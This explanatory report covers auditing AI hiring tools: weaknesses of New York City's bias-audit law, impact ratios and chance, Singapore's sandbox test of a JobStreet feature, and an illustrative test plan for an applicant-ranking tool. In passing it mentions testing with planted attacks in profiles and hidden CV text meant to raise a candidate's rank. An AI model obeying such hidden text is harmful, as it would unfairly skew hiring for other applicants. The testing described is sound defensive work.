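In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 72 of 200 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 72 in 300, and the ratio would be 0.6. Under worst-case assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios the researchers checked could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

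Some audits had little connection with real hiring. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator.

For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers may use a much higher cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio under the law is 1. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and eight of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates, which is what matters to applicants, is 0.25.

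Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found only 14 audit reports among 267 employers. Most showed acceptable ratios, and the researchers suspected that employers withheld unfavorable reports, since a lawyer might consider it less risky to break the law than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

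The city has done little to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible agency had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Penalties under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

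### When a low ratio may be chance

A low impact ratio can also be due to chance, especially if few people applied. For example, if a tool selects 20 of 50 male applicants and 15 of 50 female applicants, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, for a ratio of 0.75.

To see whether luck could explain the gap, a tester assumes that men and women have the same chance of selection, here 35%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck, is √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or about 9.5 percentage points. The observed gap of 10 points is barely larger. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

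With 200 applicants in each group, the same rates mean 80 men and 60 women. The standard error falls to 4.8 points, and the gap is about 2.1 times that. Luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time. The tester should then look for a cause, which could be bias in the tool or a real difference in the two groups' qualifications.

A large number of applicants can also reveal a problem that the four-fifths rule misses. If a tool selects 40% of 5,000 men and 36% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the rule, but a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. It is therefore sensible to consider the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

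### What a trial in Singapore took

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs companies that build or use generative AI with specialist testing firms. It opened in July 2025 after a pilot that began in February, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). One trial tested a product close to a hiring tool. *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a case study from the AI Verify Foundation, describes how the testing firm AIDX examined a feature of JobStreet, a job site owned by SEEK.

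The feature tells job seekers how well they fit a vacancy and how to stand out. It compares a person's profile with a job advertisement, as a ranking tool does, but it does not rank applicants for employers. The test used no real candidate's data. AIDX invented about 30 candidates in each of three industries, and SEEK paired them with real advertisements from April 2026.

To find invented facts, AIDX used 100 candidates and 900 reworded versions of their profiles. An AI grader split each reply into claims and checked them against the profile. To look for bias, AIDX made about 5,000 profiles that differed in race, gender, language, education or past employers. The reworded versions helped show whether replies differed because of a trait such as race or only because of the wording. AIDX did not test for bias by age, nationality, marital status or disability. It also planted harmful requests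 and ten kinds of attack in the profiles.

The product's fixed input form made testing harder. AIDX often could not state a trait and had to hint at it, and SEEK sent it the replies as spreadsheet files. According to the case study, a crash or timeout can also look like a safety refusal. Graders should record crashes and timeouts separately from refusals, or a product that keeps crashing could pass.

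The case study gives the working time, which companies seldom publish.

| Task | Workdays |
|---|---|
| Understanding the product and its inputs (AIDX) | 10 |
| Choosing the industries (AIDX) | 2 |
| Inventing the candidates (AIDX) | 3 |
| Building the test sets (AIDX) | 15 |
| Analysing the results and drafting the report (AIDX) | 10 |
| Setting up a test environment and writing code (SEEK) | 4 |

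AIDX spent 30 of its 40 days on preparation. Both companies also paid for computing, but the case study gives no prices. It recommends concentrating on the most relevant risks and reusing test environments and cases, rather than trying to cover every risk thoroughly. That advice is plausible, but it comes from a project to promote AI testing, and the case study does not report how much reuse saved. It also publishes no scores, so job seekers cannot tell how well the feature performed.

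The earlier pilot reached similar conclusions with a wider range of products. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each product had to be live or about to launch, and an outside firm had to test it. Seventeen companies and 16 testing firms took part. The foundation reports that no company had suitable test data ready and that checking only a product's final output was sometimes not enough. One tester, PRISM Eval, complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" and wanted smaller firms to have easier access to testing. Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, says human experts were essential at every stage.

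### An illustrative plan for a tool that ranks applicants

The second invented provider sells its tool to 200 employers, whose recruiters use it to choose applicants for warehouse and office jobs. The tool runs on another company's model. The people it can harm are mostly applicants, who never see it.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turned the AI Act's requirements for such a tool into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions. They developed it with staff of an Italian bank and have not yet measured whether it leads to better tools. Several of the questions help decide what to test:

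- Do the test data represent the setting in which recruiters will use the tool?
- Which languages can CVs be in, and how did the provider check any translation?
- Which features of an applicant does the provider assume will predict good work?
- What helps a recruiter understand a score well enough to question it?
- Which faults or changes in the bought model could cause errors?

The provider can investigate the question about features by removing one from a CV, such as the name of a university, and seeing how the score changes. The question about the bought model is harder to answer. Punzi and colleagues point out that under the Act, regulators get detailed documents about how a developer trained its model, but companies that build on the model get only a summary. The provider therefore has to rely mainly on tests of its own tool and on whatever the developer must disclose under their contract.

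| What could go wrong | Number of cases | Source of the cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant trait changes who makes the shortlist | 300 pairs of CVs for each of five traits: sex, ethnicity, age, disability and native language | Invented CVs and real vacancies | No split so uneven that luck would produce it less than one time in 20 |
| A good applicant misses the shortlist | 300 applicants whom two recruiters would both interview | Past applications, used with permission | At most 8 missed |
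| The tool misreads or invents part of a CV | 300 CVs in varied layouts | Invented CVs | At most 8 with a serious error |
| Hidden text in a CV raises its rank | 300 CVs with ten kinds of attack | Hired laboratory | No successful attack |
| Recruiters reject applications unread | 20 recruiters | A trial with customers | At least 15 find a strong applicant whom the tool placed eleventh |

The two CVs in a pair differ only in the trait, for example in having a man's or a woman's name. Suppose the tool shortlists only one CV in 30 of the 300 pairs. If it shortlists the man's CV in 15 of those pairs and the woman's in the other 15, it is unstable but does not clearly favour either sex. If it shortlists the man's in 22, it probably favours men, since chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. With 30 such pairs, a split of 21 to 9 is enough for the tool to fail.

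Because the plan tests five traits, a fair tool would have up to a 23% chance of failing on at least one by luck. The provider decides in advance to repeat any failed comparison once, with 300 new pairs, and to hold back the tool if it fails that comparison again.

The provider runs most of these tests, and the hired laboratory repeats the bias tests with its own CVs. The laboratory also interviews recruiters about how they use the rankings. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) recommend examining a system's results and also how people build and use it. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, and they say the evidence that it works is still early.

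After release, each employer sends the laboratory its selection rates every three months, using the cut-off its recruiters actually apply. A ratio below 0.8 between groups' rates triggers an investigation once each group has at least 200 applicants. The laboratory pools smaller employers' results only with those of employers hiring for similar jobs. A new model, ranking instruction, occupation or CV language triggers the bias tests and the test for missed applicants. A newly published way to hide text in a CV triggers the attack tests.

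### Cost, knowledge of use and complaints

The Singapore figures allow a rough estimate of what the two plans would cost. The hiring plan might take 44 days, as the JobStreet trial did, plus about 18 days of recruiters' time, for a total of about 62. The chatbot plan would take 160 days if the provider spent the 40 days AIDX took on each of its three languages, plus 15 days on the light tests and 25 on clinicians' grading. At an assumed $1,000 a day, excluding computing costs, the hiring plan would cost about $62,000 and the chatbot plan $160,000.

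That comes to $310 for each of the 200 employers and about three cents for each of the five million chatbot users, so the chatbot's provider could more easily afford to repeat its tests. The hiring tool's provider has a stronger reason to reuse its test cases.

The chatbot's provider can see what people ask, but it often can't tell how old they are or what they did after reading the answer. The hiring tool's provider knows the purpose of every request, but employers may not share the applications or their final decisions. The provider can get some of this information by contract, for instance by requiring employers to report the quarterly selection rates as a condition of sale.

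Outsiders can check a chatbot much more easily than a hiring tool. Anyone can open an account, as Common Sense Media's testers did, and a parent who sees a disturbing conversation can show it to a journalist or a lawyer. A rejected job applicant usually sees only the rejection, and cannot resubmit the same CV under another name to see whether the result changes.

Some laws try to give applicants more information. New York requires employers to tell candidates about the tool. Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and also requires notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. But an explanation of one rejection cannot show that a tool rejects women more often than men. An applicant would need the selection rates for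 that, so the hiring plan sends those rates to a laboratory outside the company.
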